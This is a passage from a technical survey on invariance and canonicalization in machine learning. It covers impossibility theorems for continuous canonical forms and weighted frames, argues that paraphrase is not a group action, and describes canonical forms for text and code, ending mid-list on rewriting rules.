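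A classifier's label changes abruptly at a decision boundary, but the underlying scores normally change gradually. A discontinuous canonicalization can make the scores jump too, even for inputs that the original model classified confidently, so a little noise in the input can change the label.

### Two points that change places

Sorting by the horizontal coordinate is not continuous, and neither is any other rule for ordering points in the plane. Suppose c were a continuous rule. Put two points at opposite ends of a stick of length 2 centered at the origin, so that the list is x = (u, −u), and slowly turn the stick through half a circle.

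1. At every angle, c must return one of the two possible orders, (u, −u) or (−u, u). It either keeps the order of the list or reverses it.
2. These two orders are never close to each other, because their first points are always a distance of 2 apart. A continuous c therefore cannot switch between them, so it keeps the order at every angle or reverses it at every angle.
3. After the half-turn, the points have changed places. If the list was (a, −a) at the start, it is now (−a, a). A rule that always keeps the order returns (a, −a) at the start and (−a, a) at the end. A rule that always reverses it returns (−a, a) and then (a, −a).
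4. But the two lists contain the same points in a different order, so c must return the same result for both. This is a contradiction.

The same proof works for more than two points if we hold the extra points still, far from the stick. So no continuous canonical form exists for the order of two or more points in two or more dimensions.

On a line the proof fails at step 2, because two numbers cannot change places without meeting. When they meet, both orders give the same list, so the rule can switch orders there without a jump, as sorting does. If no number moves by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list moves by more than ε. Suppose the k-th smallest number is v. Then k of the numbers are at most v, and after the move those k numbers are at most v + ε, so the k-th smallest rises by at most ε. By the same argument, it falls by at most ε.

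### Rotations and reflections

Now suppose the points have a fixed order, and the output should not depend on how the whole cloud is rotated. A single point in the plane is easy, because the program can rotate it onto the positive horizontal axis, where only its distance from the origin matters. With two points, the program could rotate the whole cloud so that the first point lands on that axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0) and the second at (0, 3), no rotation is needed. But if the first moves to (−0.001, 0), the program has to rotate the cloud by 180 degrees, which moves the second point to (0, −3).

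Dym and colleagues prove that every rule has such a jump somewhere if there are at least two dimensions and at least as many points as dimensions. If reflections count as well as rotations, there must be more points than dimensions. These conditions are exact, because a continuous canonical form exists whenever there are fewer points than they require. For rotations and reflections, the program can compute the matrix of inner products of all pairs of points and take its square root. The columns of the result are a new set of points with the same lengths and angles, and they do not depend on how the original was rotated or reflected.

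The stick argument does not work for rotations, because a rotation can change gradually and a reordering cannot. The proof for two points in the plane uses topology instead. If we fix the overall size of the cloud, the possible values of its four coordinates form a three-dimensional sphere in four-dimensional space. If we also ignore rotations, two quantities describe the cloud, the relative distances of the points from the origin and the angle between them. These behave like latitude and longitude, so the orbits form an ordinary globe. At one pole the first point is at the origin, and at the other pole the second point is.

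A continuous canonical form would assign each place on the globe its own cloud, and these clouds would form a copy of the globe inside the larger sphere. Any globe inside a three-dimensional sphere can shrink gradually to a single point. Mapping each cloud to its orbit during the shrinking would then shrink the original globe to a point within its own surface, which is impossible. For higher dimensions, Dym and colleagues show that a continuous canonical form in d dimensions would yield one in d − 1 dimensions, and so on down to the plane, where none exists. They leave open whether rotations still prevent a continuous form when the points have no order.

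### Small frames fail too

Averaging over a few transformations with equal weights, instead of choosing one, does not solve the problem. For a finite group, Dym and colleagues consider the inputs that every transformation except "do nothing" changes. If these inputs are connected, meaning that one can move continuously between any two of them without leaving the set, a frame that keeps every continuous model continuous must contain the whole group.

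The proof is similar to the one for the stick. The frame T(x) cannot gain or lose a reordering along a path through lists of distinct points, because the average of some sharply peaked model would jump. T(x) is therefore the same set T everywhere. A frame must satisfy T(gx) = gT(x), so T = gT for every g. If T contains one reordering k, it contains gk for every g, and so contains every reordering.

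For reorderings of distinct points in two or more dimensions, no equal-weight frame smaller than full group averaging preserves continuity. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite frame does. The frame based on a point cloud's main axes has only four members. It jumps near clouds that spread equally in all directions, and no other choice of four would avoid jumps altogether.

### Weighted frames

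A jump does no harm if the copy that jumps has no weight at that moment. In a *weighted frame*, the average becomes

F(x) = Σ w(k, x) f(k⁻¹x), summing over the transformations k in the frame,

where the weights w depend on the input and add up to 1. For the two points at the start, we can use two orders, one from sorting by horizontal coordinate and one from sorting by height. Each gets a weight proportional to the gap between the points in its own direction. The gaps are 0.001 and 4, so the horizontal order gets a weight of about 0.00025. The model returns 5 for that order and 1 for the other, and the average is 1.001. After the point moves, the horizontal order has flipped and both orders give 1. The output has changed by 0.001 instead of 4. F is still invariant, because the weights depend on where the points are and not on their order in the list.

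Two sorting directions are enough for two points in the plane, but three points need four. For any three different directions, some triangle has one side perpendicular to each, so sorting along any of them leaves two corners tied. With four different directions, at least one has no tie. In general, (n − 1)d directions are enough for n distinct points in d dimensions. For 100 points in space, that is 297 sorted copies, while the number of possible orders has 158 digits.

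If points may coincide, this frame no longer works, and Dym and colleagues replace it with one that averages over every possible sorting direction. For rotations in the plane, the program rotates the input to put each point in turn on the horizontal axis, and a point's weight drops to zero as it approaches the origin. The table gives the frame sizes for n points in d ≥ 2 dimensions.

| Symmetry | Continuous canonical form? | Equal-weight frame | Weighted frame that suffices |
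|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the cloud | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reordering distinct points | No | n! | (n − 1)d |
| Reordering any points | No | n! | n^(2(d−1)) |
| Rotations, n ≥ d | No | Infinite (proved for d = 2) | n(n − 1)…(n − d + 2) |
| Rotations and reflections, n > d | No | More than 1 | 2n(n − 1)…(n − d + 2) |

The last two formulas give n and 2n for the plane, and n(n − 1) and 2n(n − 1) for space. These guarantees cover invariant outputs. For equivariant outputs, any transformation that leaves the input unchanged must also leave the output of the model f unchanged. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2024) extends weighted frames to groups with no limit on the size of a transformation, such as stretching by any factor.

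### Consequences for invariant networks

Group averaging keeps a continuous model continuous, but the model must run once per transformation. Networks that combine the elements by a sum, an average or a maximum, such as Deep Sets, also preserve continuity. The theorems do not apply to these networks because a sum is not a member of the orbit. A sum can summarize a point cloud continuously because, unlike a canonical form, it does not have to be a point cloud itself. That requirement is also the main attraction of a canonical form, since an existing model can then take it as input.

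Dym and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They took a canonicalizer from the code library accompanying the work of Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, trained it on 3D shapes, and compared its outputs on pairs of nearly identical point clouds. Near a random cloud, the two canonical forms differed by about 0.002% of their size. Near a cloud whose points all lie in one direction from the origin, they differed by 111%. The main network's outputs differed by 0.09% near the random cloud and 4.1% near the other, so the network reduced the jump considerably but did not remove it.

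A second experiment measured how continuity affects accuracy. The researchers turned images of handwritten digits into clouds of 100 randomly ordered points and trained a small ordinary network to recognize the digits. They approximated the weighted frames by sampling a few random sorting directions.

| Method | 1 run per input | 5 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance | 25.5% | | |
| Sorting by horizontal coordinate | 85.6% | | |
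| Weighted frame for distinct points | 75.5% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Weighted frame for all points | 74.2% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Random reorderings | 21.0% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

Most of the gain came from removing the arbitrary order, which sorting, the discontinuous rule, does in one run. The weighted frames needed five runs to match it and 25 to beat it by about three points. They also lost the exact invariance of sorting because they used random directions.

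### Letting the network choose

The impossibility theorems concern a rule c that has to work with every model f. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* avoids them by letting the rule depend on f. The network has a separate score fⱼ for each class j, and the program rotates the input to whichever position makes that score highest:

Fⱼ(x) = max fⱼ(gx), taking the maximum over every g in the group.

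To decide whether a picture shows a horse, the program turns the picture until it looks as much like a horse as possible. It does the same for every other animal, then picks the class with the highest Fⱼ.

Fⱼ is invariant because x and hx have the same rotated copies, and so the same maximum. It is also continuous, because if x moves slightly, every rotated copy moves slightly too, so each score changes by at most some small δ, and so does the maximum. The best rotation can still jump. If the upright copy scores 0.80 and a sideways one 0.79, a tiny change in x can reverse their order and switch the best rotation. But both rotations have the same score at the moment of the switch, so the output does not jump.

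Unlike the pretrained image classifiers that did poorly with equizero, this network trains with the search in place, so it can learn to give low scores to shapes in unhelpful positions. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes in 40 classes, with random rotations in training and testing. PointNet and DGCNN are two standard networks for point clouds.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
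|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.7% | 88.6% |
| Extra rotated training copies | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Symmetric layers | 77.2% | 90.2% |
| Learned canonical form | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Adaptive canonicalization | 81.1% | 91.6% |

Adaptive canonicalization beat the best alternative by 1.4 points in both columns. The gain may not come from continuity, since the method also chooses a separate rotation for each class, unlike a learned canonical form.

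That choice takes a lot of computation, because 40 classes require 40 searches for every shape. The method is limited to classification so far, and the proofs assume that the program finds the true maximum. In practice it tries a finite sample of rotations and improves the best one by gradient descent, so the invariance is only approximate, as in the test-time searches described above.

### Making the jumps rare

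The other response is to accept the jumps and put them where few inputs will meet them. Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026), in *Lexican*, do this for molecules and other clouds of labelled points in space. Their method, LexiCan, works as follows:

1. Move the centre of the cloud to the origin.
2. Find the point farthest from the origin and turn the cloud until that point is straight above it. If several points tie, prefer those with the rarest label, such as the least common chemical element, and try each one that is left.
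3. Look down this axis and go round the other points in a circle, recording each one's label, distance from the axis, angle to the next point, and height.
4. Compare the records from every possible starting point and keep the one that comes first in dictionary order. Turn the cloud so that its starting point faces a fixed direction.

If step 2 left several candidates, the program keeps the result that comes first in dictionary order. None of the quantities it compares depends on how the molecule was rotated, so the canonical form is provably invariant. But it cannot be continuous everywhere, because all the points may have different labels, and then the theorem for rotations applies. For example, it can jump where two atoms are almost equally far from the centre.

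Sanchez and colleagues prove that LexiCan is stable around almost every cloud: if the points move by a small enough amount, the canonical form moves by at most a constant times that amount. This guarantee is weak, because sorting points by their horizontal coordinate also satisfies it, since sorting jumps only where two coordinates are equal. The guarantee also leaves out exactly symmetric clouds, and many molecules are close to symmetric.

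They therefore measured stability on QM-sym, a database of symmetric molecules. They compared LexiCan with alignment to the cloud's main axes and with ASUN, an earlier method that detects a molecule's symmetries. The table gives the share of small disturbances that moved the canonical form by more than 0.1.

| Size of disturbance | Main axes | ASUN | LexiCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
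| 10⁻⁶ | 51.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 51.9% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10⁻² | 54.3% | 78.6% | 52.2% |

The smallest disturbances did not make LexiCan's canonical form jump, but LexiCan did no better than ASUN at 10⁻⁴, and at 10⁻² more than half of the disturbances still caused a jump. In another test, the researchers gradually twisted a hydrogen peroxide molecule through a symmetric shape. Across 12 rotated copies, LexiCan's canonical form jumped 24 times, compared with 46 times for ASUN's and three times for the one based on the main axes.

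LexiCan was far better at invariance than ASUN or alignment to the main axes. Sanchez and colleagues rotated and shifted each of 188,249 molecules ten times and compared the canonical forms. LexiCan's forms never differed by more than 0.1 ångström, about a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. The forms differed by more than that for 43.8% of the molecules with ASUN, and for 99.9% with alignment to the main axes.

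A tolerance determines how LexiCan handles near-ties. At the standard setting of 10⁻³, it may treat two lengths as equal if they differ by less than a thousandth of the cloud's radius. With a higher tolerance, fewer small disturbances change the outcome of a comparison. But if LexiCan treats two slightly different candidates as equal, the one it keeps can depend on how the molecule was rotated, in which case the invariance is no longer exact. The following results are for 1,000 molecules, and the second column gives the share of disturbances that moved the canonical form more than ten times as far as the input.

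| Tolerance | Amplified disturbances | Molecules that failed the invariance test | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 53.4% | 0 | 1.3 ms |
| 10⁻⁵ | 37.3% | 0 | 1.8 ms |
| 10⁻³ | 20.8% | 0 | 1.8 ms |
| 10⁻¹ | 3.6% | 0 | 2.0 ms |

The expected loss of invariance did not appear, even at the highest tolerance, but the test detects only differences above 0.1 ångström.

Greater stability did not clearly improve accuracy. A transformer that predicted how easily an electric field distorts a molecule had an average error of 0.81 without canonicalization, 0.46 with ASUN and 0.40 with LexiCan. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁵, which makes LexiCan less stable, gave an error of 0.38, a difference within the variation between training runs. On 3D shapes, the lower tolerance made little difference to three of four networks and reduced the fourth's accuracy by about five points.

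### Text and embeddings

The theorems do not apply directly to text, because their proofs rely on a continuous path between inputs, and there is none between strings such as "Nile" and "Rhine". Sorting a question's options alphabetically, for example, gives a valid canonical form.

Small edits can still change the order. If someone writes "The Nile" instead of "Nile", alphabetical sorting moves that option from before "Rhine" to after it, and an ordinary language model may then answer differently. Every ordering rule has this weakness. A list of two options (A, B) can be turned into (B, A) by editing one character at a time, without ever making the options identical. The rule must return the same list for (A, B) and (B, A), so it swaps the options in one case and not in the other. Somewhere along the way, a single edit must therefore change whether the rule swaps them.

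The theorems do apply when the canonicalizer works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so two of them can swap places continuously without ever being equal, as the ends of the stick did. No rule for ordering them is therefore continuous, and the only equal-weight frame that preserves continuity contains every order.

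Reducing each embedding to a single relevance score doesn't make the canonical form continuous. The sorted scores change continuously, but the order of the documents does not. PINE, for example, places the most relevant documents nearest to the one that is attending. When two relevance scores cross, the two documents swap positions, and the layer's output can jump. Set-LLM and tree attention never rank the options, so their outputs change continuously with the embeddings.

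The theorems show that no ordering rule can rule out jumps for every model. But real prompts occupy only scattered points in the space of embeddings, so two similar prompts might never fall on opposite sides of a jump.

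## Why paraphrase is not a group action

A language model should give the same answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?", just as it should when the same options are listed in a different order. But the proof for group averaging requires a group that connects the related inputs. The group is obvious for rotations and reorderings, whereas someone first has to find one for paraphrase.

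Kiddon and Domingos, in *Symmetry-Based Semantic Parsing*, proposed a group of reversible transformations that apply throughout a language and never change the meaning. The orbit of a sentence then contains every sentence with the same meaning. A few transformations can generate a large orbit. Swapping "William" with "Bill", "wore" with "donned" and "sunglasses" with "shades" gives eight versions of "William wore sunglasses", and a rule that switches between active and passive doubles that to 16. If these rules held everywhere, averaging a model's answers over the 16 versions would make it exactly invariant to them.

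### Rules that apply only in some contexts

Paraphrase meets two of the requirements for a group, an identity and associativity. Doing nothing to a sentence preserves its meaning, so it serves as the identity. Associativity holds for any rewriting rules, because three rules applied in a row give the same result however we bracket them.

A group action must also transform every input, but the rules don't work in every sentence. "Bill donned shades" may be close enough to "Bill wore shades" in a story about a beach trip. But "Bill donned shades all day" doesn't mean the same as "Bill wore shades all day", because "donned" means "put on". Kiddon and Domingos also give a rule that replaces "happy" with "glad", "glad" with "jolly" and "jolly" with "happy". It turns "I am glad you came" into "I am jolly you came".

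A paraphrase rule that applies only to some sentences can be extended to every sentence by leaving the rest unchanged. The extended rule stays reversible if the program makes the same decision about whether to apply it to a sentence and to its paraphrase. But recognizing the right contexts is hard even for simple grammar. A rule that turns "The shades were worn by Bill" into "Bill wore the shades" would also turn "The shades were worn by the pool" into "The pool wore the shades".

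*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) avoids this problem in the artificial command language SCAN by swapping only words that have the same function and appear in identical contexts, such as "walk", "run", "look" and "jump". Ordinary synonyms rarely meet that standard. Two expressions are exact synonyms if they can replace each other in every context without affecting the truth. According to *Cognitive synonymy* (Berto and Hornischer, 2023), linguists often regard exact synonymy as merely theoretical because nobody can test it.

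A rule can also be a group action and still change the meaning of a sentence. Swapping the two halves of a sentence around "and" is its own inverse, so it defines a group action. The swap preserves the meaning of "Lucy is a lawyer and an expert chess player". But Berto and Hornischer point out that "Lucy went to the hospital and got sick" differs from "Lucy got sick and went to the hospital" if we want to know whether the hospital was at fault.

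### Rules that cannot be undone

Many rewriting rules have no inverse because they can turn different sentences into the same one, just as replacing both "his" and "him" with "her" merges two words. For example, "She is a physician" and "She has a PhD" can both become "She is a doctor".

Let T be the paraphrase that replaces every "colour" with "color" and leaves all other text alone. Applying T twice is the same as applying it once, so TT = T. The set {e, T}, where e leaves all text unchanged, is closed under composition, but it is not a group because neither element turns "color" back into "colour".

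We can still compute the average F(x) = ½[f(x) + f(Tx)], but it isn't invariant. Suppose a model f gives the answer "blue" a score of 0.6 after the British spelling and 0.8 after the American one:

| Question | f alone | Average of f(x) and f(Tx) | f applied after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sky? | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| What color is the sky? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The invariance proof for averaging relied on the fact that gh runs through the whole group as g does. Here, with h = T, the products are eT = T and TT = T, so the average for Tx contains f(Tx) twice and never f(x). Therefore

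F(x) − F(Tx) = ½[f(x) + f(Tx)] − f(Tx) = ½[f(x) − f(Tx)].

Averaging halves the gap but doesn't close it. If we give f(Tx) a weight w instead of ½, the remaining gap is 1 − w times the original, which is zero only when w = 1. The program then always runs the model on Tx, which is canonicalization. The proof of invariance needs no inverse, since f(T(Tx)) = f(Tx).

A two-way swap of "colour" and "color" would generate a group, so averaging over that group would give exact invariance, but the swap relates fewer texts than T does. A text that contains the word three times has eight possible spellings. The swap changes all three words at once, so it only sorts the eight versions into four pairs, whereas T sends all eight to the same text.

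Applying T first hides the original spelling from the model. "Is 'colour' the British spelling?" and "Is 'color' the British spelling?" become the same question, so the model must answer one of them wrongly.

### Small changes that add up

If two rules each preserve the meaning exactly, so does one followed by the other, as a group requires. But most paraphrases preserve it only approximately, and the differences accumulate:

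1. The bath is scalding.
2. The bath is very hot.
3. The bath is hot.
4. The bath is very warm.
5. The bath is warm.
6. The bath is lukewarm.

A careless editor might accept any one of these steps, but nobody would accept the first sentence as a paraphrase of the last. Berto and Hornischer argue that this can happen even with a careful definition of synonymy. They call two sentences *cognitive synonyms* for a person if the sentences play the same role in that person's thinking. Every neighbouring pair in a series can meet this condition even if the first and last sentences don't, so cognitive synonymy may not be transitive.

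Ambiguity can make paraphrase non-transitive. "We met at the bank" can be paraphrased as "We met at the riverside" or "We met at the bank's local branch", but these two sentences don't mean the same thing.

Exact invariance, by contrast, is transitive. If f gives the same output for sentences 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on, it gives the same output for 1 and 6. A model that is provably invariant to each step in the list must therefore give the same answer for a scalding bath and a lukewarm one, even when asked whether the water is safe for a baby.

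One could insist on a much stricter notion of sameness, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman did. He wanted a test of synonymy that refers only to the things to which expressions apply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*, 2014). "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning. In *On Likeness of Meaning*, Goodman (1949) therefore also compared longer expressions built from them, such as "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture", which do apply to different things.

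The revised test separates every pair of expressions. For example, the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a description of a bachelor but not of an unmarried man, so "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in meaning. Goodman accepted that no two different expressions are exactly synonymous and that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. On this view, if only sentences with exactly the same meaning counted as related, every orbit would contain a single sentence and invariance would be useless.

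Goodman's test is probably too strict for most purposes, since a contrived phrase about bachelors doesn't affect whether a man can marry. A useful notion of paraphrase must ignore some differences, but which ones depends on the task and the people involved. Berto and Hornischer note that "groundhog" and "woodchuck", two names for the same animal, are cognitive synonyms for most zoologists but not for someone who knows only one of the words.

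Berto and Hornischer also see reasons to keep synonymy transitive. One is Leitgeb's result that an intransitive account would violate even a minimal principle of compositionality, the idea that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts.

### The group that always exists

Paraphrase would still come from a group action if sameness of meaning were a true *equivalence relation*, one that relates every item to itself, works in both directions and is transitive. Such a relation divides the items into separate classes. The permutations that keep every item in its class form a group, because they include the identity and are closed under composition and inverses. For any two members of a class, one of these permutations swaps them, so the group's orbits are exactly the classes.

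The group that permutes sentences within each paraphrase class is useless in practice, because constructing it requires knowing which sentences are paraphrases of each other. If a class consists of three phrasings of one question, they have six permutations, and each phrasing comes first in two of them. The group average is therefore the plain average of the model's answers to the three phrasings, which requires only the list of phrasings and no group theory.

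Kiddon and Domingos's definition has the same limitation. They prove that orbits correspond one to one with meanings, but they start from a function that gives the meaning of every phrase and define symmetries as the reversible transformations that preserve that meaning.

Reorderings are useful because a program can carry them out without understanding the options, and because two reorderings generate all the others. Nobody has a comparably short list of rules that generates the paraphrases of English sentences. Kiddon and Domingos propose learning such a list from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, by scoring candidate rules and adding the best first.

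Because the rules compose, a single mistake in such a list can merge two orbits. If one learned rule sends a sentence to another with a different meaning, the other rules connect each of the two to all its paraphrases, and an invariant model must then give the same answer to everything in both orbits. Kiddon and Domingos allow for ambiguity by assigning each sentence to its most probable orbit. They prove that a program can find that orbit in polynomial time, but they do not prove that two paraphrases will be assigned to the same one.

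### Symmetries of a lexicon

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) looks for symmetries in whole examples, such as a picture with a question and its answer. Suppose a picture shows one yellow and one green object, the question is "How many yellow objects?" and the answer is 1. If we swap the words "yellow" and "green" and the two colours in the picture, the answer is still correct.

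Their method uses a *lexicon*, which gives each symbol a type and records which symbols correspond to each other, such as the word "yellow" and the colour yellow in the picture. Let L(x) be the description of an example x that lists only the types of its symbols and which of them correspond. Let I(x) be 1 if the example is correct and 0 if it isn't. The central assumption is that L(x) determines I(x), so I(x) = C(L(x)) for some procedure C, which need not be known.

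Now let f replace each symbol with another of the same type, in such a way that symbols correspond after the replacement exactly when they did before. Then L(f(x)) = L(x), and so

I(f(x)) = C(L(f(x))) = C(L(x)) = I(x).

Every correct example therefore becomes another correct example. A one-way replacement doesn't guarantee this. If yellow replaces green in both the words and the picture, the picture then contains two yellow objects and the answer 1 becomes wrong.

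The method also covers paraphrase, using pairs of sentences as examples. "A groundhog ate it" and "A woodchuck ate it" form a correct pair. Swapping "groundhog" with "puma" and "woodchuck" with "cougar" gives a second correct pair, since a cougar is a puma by another name. This requires knowing that the words correspond, so the method extends a list of known synonyms to new sentences but doesn't discover new synonyms.

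The assumption about C is strong for natural language. Akyürek and Andreas note that it always holds if every word has its own type, but then f cannot replace any word, so the only symmetry is the identity. Broader types give more symmetries but also more exceptions, such as idioms. "Bucket" and "pail" are similar nouns, but "He kicked the pail" doesn't mean that he died.

In practice, Akyürek and Andreas infer the lexicon from data. They link two words if both appear in the same surrounding text, then assign the same type to all words connected by a chain of links. This can reproduce the problem with the bath. "I saw the dog" and "I saw the fish" link "dog" to "fish", and "They fish often" and "They swim often" link "fish" to "swim". "Dog" and "swim" then have the same type, and a swap can produce "They dog often".

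They used the transformed examples as extra training data. One test, CLEVR-CoGenT, asks questions about computer-generated pictures and switches the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing. The other, COGS, requires translating sentences into logical formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training data | CLEVR-CoGenT, all questions | CLEVR-CoGenT, counting questions | COGS |
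|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 73.3 | 71.0 | 66 |
| One-way replacements added | 84.4 | 76.7 | 81 |
| Swaps added | 85.9 | 80.1 | 81 |

The best earlier system scored 78.8% on CLEVR-CoGenT, while specialized methods reached 98–99% on COGS. Swaps helped most where a one-way replacement can make the answer wrong, as in counting. The one-way version did nearly as well overall, so most of the gain probably came from more varied examples and not from the proof that they are correct. The proof also covers only the training data. The networks are ordinary, so nothing guarantees that they treat an example and its swapped copy consistently.

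### Generalized grammar rules

Lexical symmetries replace single symbols, so they cannot rearrange a sentence. Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance*, argue that language needs a broader notion of symmetry than groups provide. Their rules describe a translation T from one language to another and have the form

T(A) = B₀ T(A₁) B₁ … T(Aₖ) Bₖ.

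Here A and A₁, …, Aₖ are patterns made of fixed words and variables, the Bs are fixed pieces of output, and no Aᵢ may be longer than A. The rule must hold for everything the variables may stand for. Two examples for SCAN's commands are

T(x₁ and x₂) = T(x₁) T(x₂),

T(x₁ after x₂) = T(x₂) T(x₁).

The second rule translates "run left after walk" by translating "walk" first and then "run left", which gives WALK LTURN RUN. Replacing "after" with "and" gives LTURN RUN WALK. Petrache and Trivedi point out that no word-by-word swap in the output can express this change.

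If g swaps "and" with "after" in a command, no transformation of the output alone can match its effect. "Turn left and walk" and "walk left" both translate to LTURN WALK. Applying g changes the first command to "turn left after walk", which translates to WALK LTURN, but leaves the second unchanged. Equivariance would require g to turn LTURN WALK into WALK LTURN and also to leave it unchanged. The grammar rules avoid this conflict because they refer to the parts of the command and not just to its translation.

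A program obeys the rules by construction if it translates by applying the rules themselves and each step leaves shorter pieces to translate. This works only if the rules never contradict each other. For example, "walk and run after jump" gives WALK JUMP RUN if we split it at "and" first, but JUMP WALK RUN if we split it at "after" first, so no translation can satisfy both rules for all strings. SCAN avoids the problem by allowing at most one such conjunction in a command. In general, the designer must restrict what the variables may stand for.

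Rules also have exceptions in ordinary language. "Name the boat after your mother" contains "after" but doesn't describe two actions in order. Petrache and Trivedi acknowledge that outside a few special tasks the rules are not explicit and may have many exceptions. They suggest learning rules with reinforcement learning methods, which they have not tested and expect to need a lot of computation.

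For a model that follows a rule only approximately, they define the error as a weighted sum over every way of filling in the variables. Each term is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two sides of the rule agree, and the weights shrink exponentially as the strings get longer. They prove that the sum is finite if the output's length grows at most polynomially with the input's. This makes the error usable for training, but a finite sum doesn't limit the error on any particular sentence.

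The total can be small even when errors on long inputs are large. Suppose the rule has two variables and β, the setting that controls how fast the weights shrink, is 1. Then all the commands whose variables stand for 20 words in total have a combined weight of 21 × e⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000004. A model could translate all of them wrongly without noticeably raising the error.

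## Canonical forms for text and code

Paraphrase has no usable group, but canonicalization doesn't need one. It needs an equivalence relation, which divides the inputs into classes, and a map c that is constant on each class. If we write x ~ y when x and y belong to the same class, then

x ~ y implies c(x) = c(y), and therefore f(c(x)) = f(c(y)).

A map that turns every text into an empty string also passes this test. A useful c should therefore return a member of the input's own class, so that c(x) ~ x. Two properties follow:

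- If c(x) = c(y), then x ~ c(x) = c(y) ~ y, so c never merges texts from different classes.
- Since c(x) ~ x, both have the same canonical form, so c(c(x)) = c(x). Applying c a second time changes nothing.

### Characters, keys and queries

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "é" to be written as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on a screen, but a language model may receive different tokens for them. Unicode defines a canonical form, called NFC, that replaces the pair with the single character.

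NFC doesn't merge curly and straight quotation marks, because they are different characters. *perturber* (2026), a service that makes meaning-preserving edits to text, can swap one for the other because quoting style alone can change a model's output. A designer who wants the model to ignore quoting style has to add a rule that converts both to one form.

Structured data has a similar problem. The order of the keys in a JSON object has no meaning, so a program can sort them. But a JSON schema, which describes the data a program accepts, can allow several types either by listing them together or by giving a choice between single types. Sorting the keys doesn't make these two schemas identical, because a canonical form removes only the differences its designer thought of.

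*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (Bindschaedler, 2026) uses canonical forms to recognize equivalent database queries, so that a program can reuse a stored answer. The program extracts the quantities, groupings, filters and time window from each SQL query, sorts the parts whose order doesn't matter, and looks up the resulting form among the stored ones. It never reused a wrong answer in the main tests of 1,395 queries.

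### Renaming variables

A function that takes x and returns x + 1 does the same thing as one that takes y and returns y + 1. Such programs are *alpha-equivalent*: they differ only in the names of their local variables. *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (2025) defines the relation by keeping a list of the local variables in scope for each program. Two variables correspond if their most recent introductions are at the same position in the two lists.

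A canonicalizer can rename local variables v1, v2 and so on, in the order the code introduces them. It has to follow the scopes rather than search for each name. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a program renamed the variable "a" in a maths problem by replacing every occurrence of the word, which turned "a randomly chosen point" into "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

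Renaming is also a group action, because permutations of a pool of names act on programs and have inverses. But its orbits can be smaller than the classes of alpha-equivalent programs. Suppose one program uses x in two functions, and another uses x in the first function and y in the second. The programs are alpha-equivalent, but no permutation sends x to both x and y. The canonicalizer gives both programs the same form because it treats each function's variables separately.

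In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) built invariance to renaming into a transformer for logical formulas. The network processes one copy of the input for each symbol. In copy i, symbol i has one learned vector and all the other symbols share another, so no vector depends on a name. The copies use the same weights and exchange information through an average. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, which doesn't change the average. When the answer can contain symbols, the network takes the score for symbol i from copy i, so renaming the input renames the answer in the same way.

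Researchers trained networks to find truth values that make a formula true. In one training set, the symbols always appeared in the answers in the same order. An ordinary transformer trained on this set solved 41.6% of the test formulas, and a symmetric one solved 98.0%. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7%, but when the researchers renamed five symbols in every possible way, it gave nearly as many different answers as there were renamings. A formula can have several solutions, so an answer can change and still be right.

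The computation this network needs grows with the number of symbols. Işık and Li tested up to ten, and they expect the network to be impractical for programs with hundreds of local variables. Canonical renaming takes one run however many variables there are. But it replaces informative names like total_price with names like v3, so a model trained on ordinary code may do worse on the canonical form.

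### Reordering statements

Statements that don't affect each other, such as "x = 2" and "y = 4", can swap places. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SymC, a transformer that ignores such changes. An analysis of the code first builds a graph of which statements depend on which others. The network then adds a number to each attention score, based on the two statements' positions in the graph. If independent statements swap places, their vectors and graph entries move together, so each layer is equivariant for the same reason as Set-LLM's masked layers.

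Pei and colleagues tested how well models predict the name of a function from its code, before and after reordering independent statements. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| Code Llama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |

The scores of the ordinary models hardly moved, because the predictions that got worse roughly cancelled out those that got better. Code Llama scored higher than SymC on other changes, such as renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another.

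The analysis cautiously treats any two statements that access memory as dependent. Pei and colleagues argue that extra dependencies can only add symmetries, but this is false in general. Three independent statements can run in six orders without changing the result, and a false dependency between two of them leaves only three.

Canonicalization can give an existing model the same guarantee of invariance. To order the statements in a piece of code, a program repeatedly places the alphabetically first one whose dependencies are already in place. All orderings of the same statements that respect those dependencies then produce the same text.

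### Rewriting rules

Many canonicalizers are lists of rewriting rules. These three simplify conditions such as the filters in a database query:

1. not (not A) → A
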